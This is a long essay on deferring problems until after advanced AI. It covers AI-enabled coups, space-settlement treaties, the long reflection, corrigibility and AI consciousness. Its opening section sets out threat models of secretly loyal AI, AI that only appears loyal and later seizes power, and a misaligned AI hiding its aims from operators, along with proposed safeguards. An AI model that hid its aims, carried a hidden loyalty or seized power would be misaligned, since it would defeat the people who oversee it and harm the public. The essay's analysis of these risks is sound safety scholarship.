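### Seizing power with AI

Human takeover is the most serious exception to the dilemma, because an aligned AI may cause this problem instead of solving it. One of the people the AI is aligned with may want to rule the country, and an AI that reliably obeyed him would help him more than one that didn't.

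Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) examines the danger in detail. There were more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, but hardly any in mature democracies, where soldiers are loyal to the institutions and expect other soldiers to be. Even a dictator needs people to fight for him, run his ministries and keep the economy going, and they can refuse. The report describes three ways advanced AI could remove this protection.

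First, leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that answer only to them. A head of state might want this even without planning a coup, since obedient staff are convenient, and a war or another emergency could make it hard to object. Second, an AI company's chief executive, or someone else with enough control over development, could give AI systems a secret loyalty. If these systems then did most of the work of building their successors, they could pass the loyalty on. Third, a few people might have sole access to systems much better than anybody else's at strategy, persuasion or hacking. They could use that advantage to win power by apparently legal means or by force.

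MacAskill and Moorhouse expect this risk to come earlier than the risk that AI takes over by itself. A president or chief executive already has authority, money and lawful access to the systems. A misaligned AI has none of these at the start, and has to hide its aims from the people who run it. AI could also help somebody take over before it is capable of doing so alone.

Even a short gap would leave time for a coup. The coups report concerns AI that surpasses the best human experts in the relevant fields, which is far beyond what existed when the report came out in April 2025. Superintelligence could follow such AI within months, but a coup takes much less time than that. Whether a coup succeeds depends less on the length of the gap than on whether enough other people have comparable AI during it and can use it to resist.

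Ordinary dictatorships end when the ruler dies, his allies desert him, the people rise up or a foreign army invades. AI could weaken all of these checks. Forethought's report notes that a ruler could replace even his closest supporters with AI systems, that strikes are less effective if machines can do the work, and that a country far ahead in AI might come to dominate all the others. AI could also go on pursuing his goals indefinitely. If he controls a later superintelligence, people can't ask it to restore democracy. This would be lock-in, and it would be an existential catastrophe if he ruled the whole world and used his power badly.

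The danger of a coup also remains if alignment fails, because an AI that only appears loyal might help stage one and later seize power itself.

Safeguards have to be in place before AI can meaningfully help with a coup. Even if an army inspects AI systems carefully before buying them, it may be too late if a secret loyalty has already passed through several generations of AI inside the company that made them. The report recommends that AI companies train their systems to refuse to help with coups, let outsiders check for hidden loyalties, and give several independent groups access to their strongest models. Governments should buy military AI from more than one supplier and ensure that no single person can command enough of it to seize power.

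The report acknowledges that a leader powerful enough to attempt a coup might also be powerful enough to remove these safeguards. But it argues that some safeguards, such as contract terms, can't be changed unless both parties consent, and that other powerful people would fight to keep the rest. It adds that many potential usurpers are opportunists who would act only if they had an easy chance. These arguments are more convincing about opportunists than about someone determined to seize power.

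Deferring the problem of human takeover to work on alignment first can make it worse. For example, merging all advanced AI development into one national project might end the race between companies and allow more time for safety, but it would also leave one small group with systems that nobody else could match or check.

Readers of *AI-enabled coups*, a forum post that introduced the report, questioned whether preventing such coups is a good idea. The post claims the problem would deserve attention even if a human takeover were only a tenth as bad as an AI takeover, because so few people work on it. A commenter replied that a human takeover might then be the best possible outcome. If it destroys 10% of the future's value but ends the race that makes AI takeover likely, it is better than continuing the race whenever the chance of AI takeover is above 10%.

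One of the report's researchers answered that a coup leader would find it hard to keep his AI under human supervision, since most people would oppose the coup. If the AI still handed him power instead of keeping it, alignment was probably going well, and the chance of AI takeover was already low. If that chance was 5% in the cases where a coup would succeed, the coup would lose 10% of the future's value to avoid an expected loss of 5%. Another participant in the discussion doubted that a successful coup would be such strong evidence of alignment, because a human figurehead might be useful to a misaligned AI for years.

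Most of the proposed safeguards don't require this choice. For example, a check for hidden loyalties may also find the AI's own hidden aims. Other safeguards need more care, and one commenter described a cynical response in which leaders who fear a coup put their own allies in charge of the AI companies.

### Whether AI makes other causes pointless

People also use the dilemma to argue against work that has little to do with AI, such as preventing nuclear war or improving the lives of farm animals. The philosopher Hayley Clatterbuck and her colleagues at Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that compares ways of doing good, distinguish three versions of the claim that AI will soon make such work useless, and are sceptical of all three.

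The first version of the argument relies on aligned AI to solve the other problems. The researchers ask how it would do so, because the obstacle often isn't a lack of intelligence. Good treatments for HIV exist, but by one estimate American cuts to health aid will cause 14 million deaths between 2025 and 2030. AI might make cultured meat cheap, but factories would take time to build and people might not want to eat it. The meat industry will also have AI, and may use it to make factory farming more profitable. No comparable lobby opposes eliminating malaria, so AI is more likely to solve that problem without further help. Leaving a project for later makes less sense the more it depends on laws, culture and politics as well as invention, and the more its opponents also benefit from AI.

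In the second version of the argument, misaligned AI kills everyone, so other work is wasted. But a nuclear war could also wipe out the benefits of most other work, and hardly anyone concludes that people should work only on preventing one. The researchers cite Ord's estimates in *The Precipice* of the chance of existential catastrophe within a century, 1 in 10 from AI and 1 in 1,000 from nuclear weapons, and consider this a difference of degree. If AI brings disaster in a tenth of cases, work on other causes still matters in the other nine-tenths.

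We can also use Ord's nuclear figure to see how much the first version proves. If the risk is spread evenly over the century and an aligned superintelligence ends it after ten years, only a tenth of it, or 1 in 10,000, falls within those ten years. That is a good reason to give less to projects that would reduce nuclear risk only in the 2070s, but the next ten years still need attention, because competition over AI might raise the risk and a superintelligence could not undo a war that had already happened.

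In the third version of the argument, AI will change the world so much that people should save their resources and wait until the changes settle. The researchers reply that there is always a case for waiting to learn more, so each project needs its own assessment. Some knowledge, such as whether chickens suffer, will probably remain useful. A field that stops work also loses its experts, who will be hard to replace later. And if nobody can predict what AI will do, much of today's work on AI is also in doubt.

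They also doubt that AI will arrive as a single event on which the whole future depends. In 1951 Bertrand Russell predicted that by the end of the century, barring something unforeseeable, there would be human extinction, a return to barbarism or a single world government with a monopoly on major weapons. None of these happened, and ordinary diplomacy and conventional weapons continued to matter. One failed prediction isn't much evidence about AI, but it shows that even a brilliant person can wrongly expect a major new technology to make everything else irrelevant.

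Rethink Priorities rejects only the general rule that AI makes work on other causes nearly worthless. Its researchers don't deny that work on AI may be the most important work there is. They also concede that they state the opposing argument too strongly, since someone can put AI first without calling other causes useless. They say that other work can help the arrival of AI go well (biosecurity, for instance, builds habits of international cooperation), but they don't claim that it is the best way to do so.

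In the discussion that followed, one critic thought they had criticized the wrong argument, because if AI matters far more than anything else, it makes little difference whether other projects keep all their value or half of it. Another reader proposed a milder rule, that AI cuts the value of other causes by 50% to 90%. Clatterbuck didn't want to replace one general rule with another, because AI can also raise the value of a project by making a problem worse. For example, restricting the sale of dangerous biological materials does only a little good while few people know how to misuse them, but it would do much more if AI made that knowledge common.

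This is a better reply to the milder rule than to the critic. A donor with a fixed budget has to choose the best project, and learning that her second choice is still worthwhile doesn't change her ranking. But knowing this does matter to someone whose skills are in nuclear policy, or to a funder who has been told the entire field is obsolete.

### Would the early work succeed?

These exceptions are all reasons why waiting could do harm, but they don't show that starting now would prevent it. Suppose there is a 40% chance that events settle a problem before AI can help with it. If a project has one chance in a thousand of changing the result in that case, it is worth 0.04% of what is at stake. That might still be an excellent use of money for an existential risk. But if the project's chance were one in a billion, it would hardly be worth doing, even though the problem would be just as likely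 to be settled before AI could help.

MacAskill and Moorhouse explain why opportunities close much more thoroughly than they assess how likely people are to use them. Michael Dickens takes nearly the opposite position in *We won't solve post-alignment problems by doing research* and considers pausing AI development instead. Even if he is right about research, much of what MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend is law, procurement and negotiation.

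It is somewhat encouraging that people who campaigned for democracy or against slavery before the Industrial Revolution helped shape the world that followed, although they couldn't have foreseen railways or electricity. But we remember these campaigns because they succeeded. To estimate a reformer's odds today, we would also need to know how many reformers of the 1750s had no lasting effect, and nobody has counted them.

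MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that someone in 1925 could not have foreseen most of the century's problems in any detail, so they favour measures that would improve many kinds of decisions or that look good in a wide range of futures. They add that much of this preparation would waste little effort if it proved unnecessary. That is true of letting officials use better software or shortening a notice period, where the person who makes the change can also see whether it worked, but less true of a treaty between rival powers. Negotiators could spend ten years on a treaty and have no effect on the outcome, either because they fail to agree one or because the winner ignores it.

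## Rules for space settlement

MacAskill and Moorhouse want countries to agree "far enough in advance" on rules for who may settle other stars. In Forethought's paper on the intelligence explosion, they expect AI to bring large-scale industry in space, with the first settlement probes possible soon afterwards. Judging by today's spacecraft, a treaty would seem safe to postpone. The nearest of these stars is over four light-years away, and Voyager 1, the fastest spacecraft to leave the planets behind, would take about 75,000 years to cover that distance.

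Settling space and making the rules for it are separate decisions. People would lose very little by delaying settlement, which they may be unable to undo. But if countries wait to make the rules, the first one able to launch could make them alone.

### Why settlement may be irreversible

The first probes could carry machines instead of people, and those machines could use local material to build more machines and eventually a whole civilisation. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that accelerating 10 billion one-kilogram probes to 99% of the speed of light would take less energy than the Sun emits in a minute. They also think a settled star system would be easier to defend than to attack, so whoever arrived first could keep it indefinitely. The claim that the first allocation would be permanent depends heavily on this guess, and nobody has any experience of such a war. If the guess is wrong,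 people could correct a bad allocation, but only by fighting over it.

Distance makes a launch hard to reverse even if nobody else wants the destination. At 99% of light speed, a probe reaches a star ten light-years away in about ten years and five weeks, while a radio message takes ten years. If a government changes its mind more than five weeks after the launch, its message will arrive after the probe does, and will work only if whatever the probe has built obeys it.

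The problem is worse between galaxies because space itself is expanding. In *The Edges of Our Universe*, Ord (2021) calculates that light leaving the Earth today can reach only galaxies that are now within 16.5 billion light-years. Travellers who go more than half that distance can never return or send a signal home. Half the radius encloses only an eighth of the volume, so about seven-eighths of the galaxies within reach lie beyond that halfway point. In *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization*, Olson (2022) finds that if a civilisation expands faster than about 26% of the speed of light, settlers in most of its final volume will never be able to signal their home galaxy. Nobody on Earth could find out whether those settlers were keeping to the rules, so the senders would have to get the rules right before the launch.

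### What it costs to wait

Because the universe is expanding, delay also reduces how much of it we can affect. The region within our reach has a radius of 16.5 billion light-years, which shrinks by about one light-year a year. Volume depends on the cube of the radius, so the proportional loss of volume is three times as large, or roughly one part in 5 billion a year. That is about three galaxies a year out of 20 billion. In *The Precipice*, Ord argues that only the proportion matters, and that it gives humanity no reason to rush.

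Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, considers a different loss, the fuel that stars burn with nobody there to use it. He estimates that each second of delay in settling the Virgo Supercluster, the collection of galaxies that includes our own, loses about 10²⁹ potential lives if computers can run minds, and more than 10¹³ if people have to be biological. He still concludes that reducing existential risk matters more than haste. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades wastes a tiny fraction of what they offer, whereas extinction wastes all of it. He concludes that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years.

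The table compares the two losses. The last column assumes that 10 million years of delay causes a 1% loss, the largest consistent with Bostrom's figure.

| Delay | Galaxies lost beyond reach (Ord) | Potential lost while stars burn unused (Bostrom) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 1 in 50 million | 1 in 10 million |
| 10,000 years | 1 in 500,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 million years | 0.02% | 0.1% |
| 10 million years | 0.2% | 1% |

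Together, the losses from a century's delay come to about 1 in 8 million. Waiting is worthwhile if it raises the chance of a good outcome by more than that. Ord assumes that the expansion of the universe will keep accelerating, as the standard theory predicts. If it doesn't, the losses would probably be even smaller.

Bostrom makes an exception for people who care only about those already alive or certain to be born. They should weigh speed against safety, because faster progress might let some people now living survive to enjoy the results. But this is mainly a reason to speed up medicine rather than space settlement. The Sun gives out about two billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth, which is more than enough for everyone alive today.

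A more serious drawback of waiting is that everyone stays in one place. Ord points out that a civilisation with independent settlements around many stars would be much harder to destroy. If a century's delay raised the risk of extinction by even 0.1 percentage points, the expected loss would be about 8,000 times as large as the loss of galaxies and starlight. A ban that applied only beyond the Solar System would add less risk, since people could still settle Mars or build habitats in space, although a war or a hostile superintelligence might reach those too.

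These figures also apply only if everybody waits. A country that waits while a rival launches could lose most of the reachable universe to that rival, so the small loss from a shared delay doesn't give any single country a reason to wait.

### The law so far

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 is still the basis of space law. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain opened it for signature two and a half years before the first Moon landing, when neither superpower could be sure of getting there first. More than 110 countries have joined, including every major space power. The treaty lets all countries explore and use space, but none may claim any part of it as territory by occupation, use or any other means. The ban has no outer limit, so it already covers the stars, though it doesn't stop anyone from sending probes to them.

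The treaty leaves open who owns what a miner digs up. On one reading, extracting ice from the Moon is like fishing on the high seas, where nobody owns the water but the crew owns its catch. On the other, taking the ice appropriates the Moon by using it. The first reading has an odd result for a small asteroid, because a company could come to own the whole asteroid by extracting all of it, without ever claiming territory.

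Diplomats tried to answer the question in the Moon Agreement of 1979. It describes the Moon's resources as the common heritage of mankind, and its parties promise to set up a system for managing them when mining is about to become feasible. In America the L5 Society, a group of space-settlement enthusiasts, campaigned against it, and the Senate never voted on it. Russia and China stayed out, Saudi Arabia left in 2024, and the agreement has always had fewer than twenty members. It won little support even though there was no space-mining industry to oppose it in 1979, so starting early doesn't guarantee success.

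Individual countries then answered the question themselves. In 2015 the United States passed a law that lets its citizens own the resources they extract in space. Luxembourg followed in 2017, the United Arab Emirates in 2019 and Japan in 2021. In 2020 the United States and seven other countries launched the Artemis Accords, a set of non-binding principles for exploring the Moon and beyond. Signatories accept that extracting resources is not inherently national appropriation. The accords had 65 signatories in May 2026, when Tech Times' *Artemis Accords Update* (2026) noted that Russia and China had not signed. Vietnam has since become the 78th signatory, according to NASA.

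The United Nations is still discussing rules for space resources. A working group of its space committee produced draft principles in March 2025 and made "modest but important progress" that spring, according to Open Lunar Foundation's *UNCOPUOS Legal Subcommittee 2025 Updates* (2025). Space Renaissance International's *Input to the Working Group on Legal Aspects of Space Resource Activities* (2025), a comment on the October draft, quotes a proposed sentence on whether extraction counts as appropriation. Parts of that sentence were still in brackets, and the states had reached no common understanding on it.

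According to the record of the United Nations' *Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space, Legal Subcommittee, 65th session* (2026), the group planned to circulate a consolidated draft by early September 2026 and hold up to six meetings from 24 September, aiming to reach consensus by 2027. Even then, the principles may not be binding, as a draft preamble from UNOOSA, the UN's office for outer space, includes a bracketed passage to that effect.

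By 2027 the question will have been open for sixty years. While the rest of the world left it for later, several of the countries most interested in mining answered it in their own favour, and many others have since accepted their answer. That answer may still be right, since nobody would pay for a mine whose output they couldn't sell. But this is fairly good evidence that when a rule is left for later, those with most to gain from it may end up setting it.

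### How long early rules last

MacAskill and Moorhouse worry that one country could seize the resources of the Solar System, as well as those of other stars. They give the example of Russia, which expanded its territory fifty-fold between the mid-1500s and 1900, partly thanks to better military technology, and still owes much of its power to that land. A country with a temporary lead in space could gain lasting power in a similar way by claiming asteroids and sunlight, without fighting anyone. They argue that if international law clearly forbade this, other countries would be more likely to intervene while they still could. Such a rule could work without the leading country's goodwill, but only if other countries were strong enough to enforce it.

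The Outer Space Treaty is good evidence that early rules can last. No party has left it, and the United States claimed no territory on the Moon although it was the only country to send people there. When a group of equatorial countries claimed the valuable orbit above them in 1976, other states refused to recognise the claim. Laplace's rule of succession, which Ord applied to extinction, gives a treaty that has survived 59 years a 75% chance of lasting another 20 years, about a 38% chance of lasting another 100, and about a 6% chance of lasting another 1,000. If settlement is a thousand years away, a treaty signed now will probably be gone by then, and diplomats can leave the subject alone. Early rules are most likely to matter if AI makes settlement possible within decades.

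Laplace's rule treats every year alike, though, and the treaty was easy to keep for its first sixty years because nobody could have made money from owning part of the Moon. Other treaties did worse once countries had more to gain from rejecting them. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 lasted thirty years, until the United States wanted the missile defences it had given up and withdrew with six months' notice. Several rich countries refused to accept the 1982 rules on deep-sea mining until a second agreement rewrote them in 1994, before anyone had mined the deep sea commercially.

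A country can leave the Outer Space Treaty on a year's notice. That gives its rivals some warning, but perhaps not enough if industry grows as fast as MacAskill and Moorhouse consider possible, with output doubling every few years or even months. If output doubled every three months, the departing country would be producing sixteen times as much when it left as when it gave notice.

A rule that does last may be a bad one. If the governments of 1967 had divided the stars equally among the members of the United Nations, the roughly seventy countries that have joined since, many of them colonies at the time, would have got nothing. A division made today would probably contain mistakes just as obvious in hindsight. Better enforcement would make such mistakes harder to correct, and MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI could enforce agreements indefinitely, even if both sides came to regret them. People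 who doubt that we know how to share out a galaxy should therefore want today's rules on sharing to be easy to change, and only a rule on waiting to be firm.

### Agreeing only to wait

An agreement not to send settlement probes for now avoids much of this difficulty. Governments can agree that nobody should take a star yet, even if they don't know who should eventually have it. They would also give up nothing they can do today. The agreement would give later generations time to decide what to do with the stars, as supporters of a long reflection want.

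Antarctica is an encouraging precedent. Seven countries had claimed parts of the continent by 1959, when the Antarctic Treaty froze the claims without accepting or rejecting them. The freeze has held ever since. In the 1980s governments spent six years negotiating rules for mining there, but Australia and France refused to join and the rules never took effect. In 1991 the governments agreed to ban mining instead, and from 2048 any of the main parties can ask for a review. They had managed to agree on waiting after failing to agree on how to mine. (Mining in Antarctica would be extremely expensive, so the ban hasn't faced much temptation either.)

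The planner in the forest example could keep her options open by doing nothing, because nobody else could cut down the trees. With space settlement, anyone able to launch can decide for everybody. Suppose ten countries or companies have the means, and each has a 5% chance of launching in any decade. The chance that nobody has launched is 60% after one decade and 8% after five. To keep the decision open, governments would need to have an agreement and a way to catch cheats in place before the first launch.

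Catching cheats may be easier than it sounds. Accelerating a single kilogram to 99% of the speed of light takes as much energy as exploding 130 megatons of TNT, or nearly two days' worth of the world's present electricity. A probe at 10% of light speed needs about a thousandth of that, so somebody might launch one in secret. But it would take a century to reach a star ten light-years away, and anyone who found out within about ninety years could send a faster probe and arrive first. (These figures leave out the energy needed to slow down at the other end.)

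The plan's weak point is that a country controlling most of the Solar System's resources could easily hide a launch or ignore the ban. Forbidding everyone to use those resources would be a much bigger sacrifice than leaving the stars alone, because people will want the resources sooner. Delaying settlement of the stars therefore probably requires rules for the asteroids, including the ownership rules that countries have failed to agree on since 1967.

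Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* suggests that such rules could be temporary or conditional. They might apply only once an intelligence explosion has begun, for instance, or once the space economy has grown to 1% of the size of the Earth's. This could make them easier to accept now, but the trigger has to come early enough. From 1%, the space economy would need fewer than seven doublings to match the Earth's present output. That would take nearly seven years if it doubled every year, but 20 months if it doubled every three months. Governments would also have to agree on what to count. Common estimates that include satellite television and navigation already put the space economy at more than 0.5% of the size of the Earth's.

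The agreement also needs a way to end. If every party had to consent to lifting the ban, a single government could confine humanity to one star forever, which would be an existential catastrophe by Bostrom's definition. If the ban expired on a fixed date, countries would prepare to race on that date. The parties could instead vote every fifty years on whether to renew it, with a large majority deciding. Each renewal would forfeit about one part in 17 million of what is at stake, so humanity could renew the ban a great many times and still lose very little.

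A treaty isn't urgent if settlement is still a century away. Diplomats could negotiate it in the 2070s with better knowledge, and governments will have their own reasons to stop a rival from seizing the asteroids. But negotiations are slow. The UN working group began in 2021 and, if it keeps to its timetable, will have taken six years to agree on principles for space mining, which may not be binding. A binding ban on launches could easily take fifteen years. If probes might be possible in twenty-five years, governments can wait ten years before they start negotiating, but anyone who sees a real chance of probes within fifteen years should want negotiations to start now.

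## Leaving questions of value until humanity is safe

An agreement to leave the stars alone gives people time to decide what to do with them. Some of the philosophers who want that time would use it to work out what humanity should value, a larger question that they think can wait until humanity is safe.

MacAskill took this view in 2018 in the Future of Life Institute's *Moral Uncertainty and the Path to AI Alignment with William MacAskill*, saying of where societies ought to be heading that "the key thing is to punt it". He would reduce the risk of extinction almost to zero, build a society that keeps its options open, and then spend perhaps a million years on that question. He and Ord call this last period the long reflection. Ord's *The Precipice*, quoted in *For A Deep Reflection*, also places it after humanity has secured its future and has "room to breathe".

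Proponents of waiting argue mainly that people in the past were confident about morality and badly wrong. In an interview reproduced in *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020), MacAskill gives the example of Aristotle, who was brilliant and took ethics seriously, yet thought slavery was justified because some people's good lives depended on it. We probably make mistakes as bad as his without noticing. MacAskill also points out that a few centuries ago, a plan to give society what it wanted would in practice have given white men what they wanted.

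*‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea* (Hanson, 2021) lists proposals for the length of the reflection, which run from centuries to millions of years. MacAskill compares ten thousand years of thought by a civilisation that may last billions of years to the few minutes a person should spend thinking before choosing a career. By Ord and Bostrom's estimates, delaying space settlement by even a million years would lose only about a thousandth of what is at stake.

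MacAskill imagines billions of people debating, with AI systems supplying arguments while people make the judgements or hand them over to AI very gradually. He thought it would be reckless to tell an obedient AI to find out what is right and then do it, although he is sympathetic to the idea that there is a right answer. Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) places the long reflection within the broader idea of a "viatopia", a society on course for a nearly ideal future, whatever that turns out to be. Such a society would probably have little risk of catastrophe, a good record of avoiding wars, and public debates in which better arguments tend to win. MacAskill thinks a society can prepare for a good future without knowing what it looks like, just as a teenager can see that an education will help before she knows what she wants to do with her life.

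### The option-value argument

Something has option value if keeping it allows a better-informed choice later. Bostrom applied the idea to civilisation as a whole, and Rozendal (2019), in *Extinction risk reduction has little option value*, sets out his reasoning roughly like this:

1. We are deeply uncertain about what humanity should ultimately aim for.
2. If so, there is great option value in preserving our ability to recognise what is valuable and to steer towards it.
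3. Preventing extinction preserves that ability.

Conclusion: preventing extinction has great option value.

This resembles the forest example, with extinction as the act nobody can undo. It appeals partly because people can accept it without agreeing on much else. Someone who wants a galaxy full of art and someone who mainly wants less suffering both seem to have a reason to keep the choice open.

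On this view, preventing extinction is a way of deferring. A donor who funds defences against engineered pandemics can leave it to her descendants to work out whether their worst problem is poverty, cruelty to animals or something nobody has thought of yet, but she does have to decide how to stop a pandemic. Another donor might train researchers to work on extinction risk in twenty years. He defers the choice of method but has already chosen the problem, so neither donor defers more than the other in every respect.

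### What the option depends on

Rozendal's objection is to premise 2. An option is worth little to someone who can't or won't use it, so the argument needs three things to be true of later people:

- They are free to choose, because no ruler, AI system or earlier generation has made the choice for them.
- They want to find the right answer, even if it goes against their interests.
- They can act on it, which for a whole civilisation means acting together.

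*Viatopia and Buy-In* is optimistic about the second condition. It argues that most people are satisfied once they have enough, so with the abundance AI could bring, humanity would naturally start reflecting on its values. But satisfied people may also stop asking whether anything is wrong.

To see how much the conditions matter, suppose that two moral views are equally likely to be right. A future that follows the right view is worth 100, a future that follows the wrong one is worth −60, and extinction is worth 0. If people pick a view at random and lock it in, the expected value is 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 60 = 20. If they find the right view and follow it, they get 100. The option of choosing later therefore adds 80, but only when all three conditions hold. If *f*, *m* and *a* are the chances that later people are free, motivated and able to act, and a failure of any condition leaves them no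 better off than a random pick, then

value of survival = 20 + 80 × *f* × *m* × *a*

The third column of the table uses this formula. The last column assumes that when a condition fails, the future is worth −20 on average, because people who aren't free or don't care about the answer do worse than chance.

| Chance of each condition | Chance that all three hold | Value of survival if failure means a random pick | Value of survival if failure means a bad future |
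|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 100 | 100 |
| 90% | 73% | 78 | 67 |
| 70% | 34% | 47 | 21 |
| 50% | 12.5% | 30 | −5 |

Survival loses more than half its value if each of the three conditions has a 70% chance of holding, even though 70% sounds fairly good for any one of them. The calculation assumes the conditions are independent, which is too pessimistic, since a free society is probably also better at acting on what it learns. If the conditions always held or failed together, the third figure in that row would be 76 instead of 47.

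People can also work on the conditions now. In the 70% row, if the risk of extinction is 10%, cutting that risk by one percentage point adds 0.47 to the expected value of the future, while making one of the conditions a percentage point more likely adds 0.35. If failure means a bad future, the figures are 0.21 and 0.53, so a percentage point gained on a condition does more good. The figures don't show which percentage point is easier to gain, but they fit a change in MacAskill's emphasis. In 2018 he put extinction first, whereas in Future of Life Institute's *We're Not Ready for AGI (with Will MacAskill)* he argues that improving the quality of the future deserves equal priority with preventing catastrophe.

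### An option that fails when people need it

MacAskill wrote in 2014 that if humanity survives, it can always let itself die out later. The −5 in the table points to the best-known criticism of this option-value argument. Brauner and Grosse-Holz, in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, answer that most of the expected suffering lies in futures controlled by indifferent or malicious agents, who would choose worse than we would. Lukas Gloor, whom MichaelA also quotes, adds that if wise and modest altruists control the future, they will already have averted most of the bad outcomes. Letting humanity die out is therefore an option mainly for people who have little need to use it.

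This is a strong reply to the claim that later people can stop if things go badly, since people living in a dystopia are unlikely to have a say in whether it ends. It is a weaker reply to the broader argument, because wise, free and well-organised people could still fill the galaxy with the wrong thing if they hadn't yet found out what the right thing was. In the example, all 80 points come from avoiding that mistake.

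The critics don't recommend letting humanity die out. *The option value argument doesn’t work when it’s most needed* concludes that some resources should go to preventing the worst futures in advance. One commenter there is more pessimistic and thinks even careful reflection could end badly, because many people value retribution or would accept enormous suffering in exchange for enormous happiness. The commenter would trust the option more if they alone held it. Someone with unusual values therefore has less reason to leave the choice to humanity than someone whose values are widely shared.

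*Long reflection*, an EA Forum entry, reports a different criticism, which is that getting rid of nearly all existential risk would itself take large, irreversible decisions about world government, settling space and enhancing human minds. The reflection was supposed to inform those decisions. For instance, a world authority strong enough to stop anybody from creating a plague might also be strong enough to silence people who want to abolish that authority.

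Hanson calls the long reflection a "spectacularly bad idea". Ord has since objected that Hanson attacks a version that delays all new technology until the reflection is over. Ord would hold back only radical steps, such as building superintelligence or spreading through the galaxy, until people had assessed each one and found it worth taking. This version would sacrifice much less, but somebody would still have to decide what counts as radical and enforce the decision for thousands of years. Ord also concedes that removing every danger first and reflecting afterwards is a simplification. In practice the two would overlap, and people would have to make some irreversible decisions with whatever moral understanding they had at the time.

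### Fixed values or obedience

In a 2025 online symposium on existential choices, MacAskill said that this kind of deferral works often but not always. As a case where it fails, he noted that people may be able to seize power with AI before AI can take over by itself. Dickens thinks superintelligence leaves very few questions that can safely wait.

Dickens (2026) argues in *Pausing AI Is the Best Answer to Post-Alignment Problems* that an aligned superintelligence must either have fixed values or be corrigible, meaning that it obeys the people in charge and lets them change its goals. Fixed values would require philosophers to finish their work before anyone switches it on. A corrigible superintelligence could help humanity reflect afterwards, but the first person to control it could take over the world. Giving everybody access would prevent that, but some people would use it to do enormous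 harm. Reflecting after superintelligence would therefore require an impartial system for governing the AI, but Dickens expects a few company or government leaders to control it instead.

The best reply is that there are many possibilities between the two. In a February 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, MacAskill describes a spectrum from an AI as obedient as a hammer to one that has only its own goals. Today's systems are in between, since they obey most requests and refuse some. He suggests that a more advanced AI could have a very broad goal, such as a world in which power is widely distributed, AI systems are not in charge and people are able to reflect. A commenter in *AI 161 Part 2 Every Debate on AI* imagines something similar, a superintelligence that enforces a few hard limits, especially against building rivals, and leaves people free within them. In both cases, humanity's values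 could still change even though the AI's would be fixed.

MacAskill isn't sure that this is safer than plain obedience, and he regards the question as an empirical one. An AI with no goals of its own has no reason to seek power, and if it ever did, its designers would know at once that something had gone wrong. But an AI learns from the writing of people who have goals, so if its designers give it no goals, it may acquire one they didn't choose.

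Dickens accepts that a middle way may exist but thinks it is very far off. It would also require some answers in advance. For example, an AI that protects people's ability to reflect has to distinguish argument from manipulation. If its designers draw that line in the wrong place, the AI may prevent people from hearing the case for moving it. Answering such questions in advance is still a much smaller task than deciding what the whole future should contain.

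A commenter on Dickens's 2026 essay thinks the remaining problem is political rather than philosophical. The commenter argues that whoever controls an obedient superintelligence will want it to pursue what they would want after full reflection, and that it can then take care of animals, AI welfare and everything else they care about. On this view, all that matters is who is in the room when somebody first switches it on. Dickens found most of this argument reasonable but saw "basically zero chance" that good people would win such a struggle. If he is right, deferring questions of value means leaving them to the people who most want power.

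### Good philosophy and persuasive philosophy

Wei Dai, a programmer known for his work on cryptography, has a different worry about leaving these questions to AI. In a comment on the same essay, he points out that an AI could be superhuman at everything else and still be bad at philosophy. Philosophy is as hard to check as conceptual work on alignment, so a company that rewards an AI for philosophy that people like may get philosophy that is merely persuasive.

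In *We won't solve post-alignment problems by doing research*, Dickens says experts can tell that Kant is a better philosopher than an undergraduate, but he doubts they can tell whether Kant is better than Hume. He thinks the problems that AI raises need better work than Kant's or Hume's. He also expects AI to become good at AI research before it becomes good at philosophy, so superintelligence would arrive before these problems are solved.

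A reader called calebp replied that a superintelligence would almost by definition be better at philosophy than people, and that AI of human ability can solve any problem people can. That would be enough to improve on human philosophers, but people would still have to decide whether to believe the AI's conclusions. If it concluded that humanity should fill the galaxy with tiny, blissful minds, nobody could test that by experiment, and acting on it would be hard to undo.

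Wei Dai (2026) does not think much better of human philosophers. In *The Long (Self-)Correction*, he argues that people lack a workable moral theory, are poor at long-term strategy and don't realise how bad they are at either. He adds that they care a great deal about status and that flattery or a clever argument can easily mislead them. More time to think won't necessarily correct these faults, so he proposes a "long self-correction" before anyone builds superintelligence. People have made moral and intellectual progress over the centuries, for rather mysterious reasons, and he hopes this will continue if nobody gains the power to stop it.

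Ord replied that he agreed with most of this and saw the two proposals as parts of the same thing. He wasn't sure how to define precisely the claim that humans are bad at philosophy. He argued that people have made dramatic progress over three thousand years, even though very few were free to think about such questions for most of that time, so a few thousand more years might be enough. He too had always meant the reflection to come before superintelligence, with the help of safer and narrower tools.

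They still disagree about the order. Ord wants to deal with the immediate dangers before humanity takes up questions of value. Wei Dai believes humanity won't be secure until the correction is nearly complete, because overconfident people could end it early and commit everyone to a mistake. Ord expects such traps to develop slowly enough for people to notice them. That has often been true, but powerful AI would give people less time.

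Another commenter suspects that moral progress comes from changing incentives. Rich societies have machines instead of slaves, and public figures gain from appearing kind. Most people say they oppose cruelty to animals but keep paying for it. If the commenter is right, extra centuries won't help unless incentives also improve. Incentives probably explain part of the progress, but many historians think Britain abolished slavery while it was still profitable.

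### AI systems that may be conscious

Whether an AI system can be conscious, meaning that it feels like something to be one, seems an ideal question to defer. Philosophers have argued about consciousness for centuries and scientists have no agreed theory of it, but both may know much more in fifty years. Meanwhile, though, companies are running AI systems on an enormous scale.

Some decisions can wait for a theory, such as whether an AI should vote, own property or count for as much as a person. Deciding in its favour too soon would be risky, because an operator could copy a voting AI a million times and outvote a country. The copies could then help defeat any attempt to take the vote away.

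The question of whether AI systems suffer can't be postponed in the same way. If today's systems suffer, they suffer while they run, and a theory that arrives in 2075 will be too late to prevent it. People can at least keep the models so that later researchers can study them and perhaps make amends to them. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about two terabytes, which costs less than $1,000 a year to store at ordinary cloud prices. In November 2025 Anthropic promised to keep the parameters of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists.

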